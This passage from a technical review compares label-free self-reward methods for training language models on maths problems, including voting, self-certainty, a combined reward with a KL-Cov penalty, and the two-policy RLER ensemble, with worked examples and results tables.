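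Fine-tuning the model on written-out reasoning first made voting work where it had failed. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Base on about 43,500 mathematics problems, using either written-out reasoning or only the final solutions. Training with the voting reward then improved the model that had learned from reasoning but not the one that had learned from solutions. The gain was larger when the model had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The reasoning examples all led to verified answers, so the model received outside supervision before the self-reward training.

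They attribute the difference to faithfulness, or whether the written steps support the answer. Llama's correct answers in mathematics were less often faithful than Qwen's, and fine-tuning on reasoning raised the share of faithful ones. But this fine-tuning also makes solutions longer and probably changes how the model searches for an answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause.

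### Combining agreement with confidence

If the rewards fail in different ways, combining two of them might close off both failures. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, combined self-certainty with EMPO's reward, the share of samples that reach the same answer. They normalized each reward within the group of answers to a problem and then took the average of the two:

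advantage = 0.5 · (normalized share) + 0.5 · (normalized self-certainty)

The order matters because self-certainty can vary by several units, whereas a share can't exceed 1. The next table uses invented self-certainty values for the six pen samples.

| Sample | Final answer | Share | Self-certainty | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3/6 | 22 | +0.07 | +0.45 |
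| B | 24 | 3/6 | 21 | −0.54 | +0.14 |
| C | 72 | 2/6 | 25 | +1.80 | +0.69 |
| D | 72 | 2/6 | 23 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
| E | 24 | 3/6 | 21 | −0.54 | +0.14 |
| F | 54 | 1/6 | 20 | −1.36 | −1.51 |

Adding the raw rewards gives nearly the same result as self-certainty alone and penalizes two correct samples. Normalizing the rewards before adding them gives agreement more weight, so all three correct samples get a positive advantage. The short wrong answer C still ranks first because its high self-certainty outweighs its lack of agreement with other samples.

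The method also includes KL-Cov, a penalty on changes in the probabilities of selected tokens. For each token, KL-Cov multiplies how far the log-probability is above the batch average by how far the advantage is above average. It penalises only the 2% of tokens with the largest products. These include already probable tokens in highly rewarded answers, and reinforcing such tokens soon makes the policy less varied.

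Joarder and colleagues trained four Qwen models on the MATH problems and compared the method with self-certainty alone and with ground truth. The table shows how much of each run's best GSM8K accuracy remained at the end of training.

| Model | Steps | Self-certainty (%) | Combined, with KL-Cov (%) | Ground truth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
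| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 |

The self-certainty results help explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which He and colleagues used, declined gradually here too, while Qwen2.5-7B had fallen to zero by step 100. The slow decline therefore seems to depend partly on the model.

The parts of the method were also tested separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With agreement alone, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, and answers became longer. With self-certainty alone, answers shrank from about 990 tokens to 100. Combining the two rewards without the KL-Cov penalty delayed the collapse until about step 240, and adding the penalty delayed it further.

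The full method improves stability more than peak accuracy. On GSM8K, agreement alone reached 75.0% at step 60, compared with 68.3% for the full method at step 160, so a developer who knew when to stop training might prefer the simpler reward on that test. On MATH500, agreement alone had fallen to 35.4% by step 120, while the full method scored 51.6% at step 160.

A run of 340 steps also can't rule out a later collapse. At 126 problems per step, it processed about 43,000 problems, counting repeats, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run processed about 64,000 before it failed. Joarder and colleagues claim only resistance to collapse. Each of their curves comes from a single run, their reward included a small bonus for using the correct answer format, and the comparison had no random-reward control.

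### An ensemble of two policies

Both of those rewards still come from one policy, which can become confident and unanimous about the same mistake. According to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), when a vote picks the wrong answer, the share of incorrect rewards equals the winner's share of the samples plus the correct answer's share. If the wrong answer, 72, wins with 50% of the samples and the correct answer, 24, has 30%, 80% of the rewards are wrong. This share tends to rise as the policy becomes more confident in 72.

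Tan and colleagues added errors to the true rewards for synthetic arithmetic problems and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones, even when the total error was the same.

Their method, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two copies of the model on different parts of the data. For each problem, both copies write eight answers, and the 16 answers share one vote. An answer's reward is

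r = (1 − α) · (its share of the answers) + α · (1 if it won the vote, otherwise 0)

The weight α increases with the two copies' confidence in the winning answer. Suppose one copy answers 72 five times and 24 three times, while the other answers 24 six times and 72 twice. On its own, the first copy would have trained towards 72, but 24 wins the joint vote by nine to seven. If α is 0.56, each 24 gets a reward of about 0.81 and each 72 about 0.19. RLER also limits how many samples of each answer enter training and merges the two copies into one model at the end.

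The method uses no labels or outside judge, so it's still a self-reward in a broad sense. But both copies start from the same weights, and the joint vote won't remove a misreading they share.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the DAPO problems, using 16 answers per problem. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of eight answers is correct.

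| Training | Accuracy (%) | Solved in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Prompted judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of samples | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority voting | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Ground truth | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER beat the best other label-free method by 2.2 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 6.2%. Accuracy kept improving as Tan and colleagues increased the training data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples. But after training with any of the label-free methods, including RLER, the model solved fewer problems than before when given eight attempts at each. Song and colleagues had measured a similar loss after training on filtered answers.

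The choice of model makes the absolute gains hard to interpret. RLER added 18.3 points on MATH500, which is less than random rewards added to the same model in *Spurious Rewards*. The two studies used different prompts and evaluations, so RLER may still be better than random rewards, but the comparison in the table needed a random-reward run to test this. The ranking of the label-free methods is more informative because they all started from the same model.

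The prompted judge did worst and left the model well below its starting point. In the arithmetic experiments, the judge's rewards depended less on the policy's confidence overall, but they could still follow it closely when the answer was wrong. One poor result with one model isn't enough to establish how prompted judges compare with the other signals, especially since verdicts beat an entropy reward on He and colleagues' Countdown puzzles. Comparisons like these seldom include grading prompts. They mostly use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on tasks whose answers a program can check, so they can't show which reward would work best for a larger model or for writing an essay.
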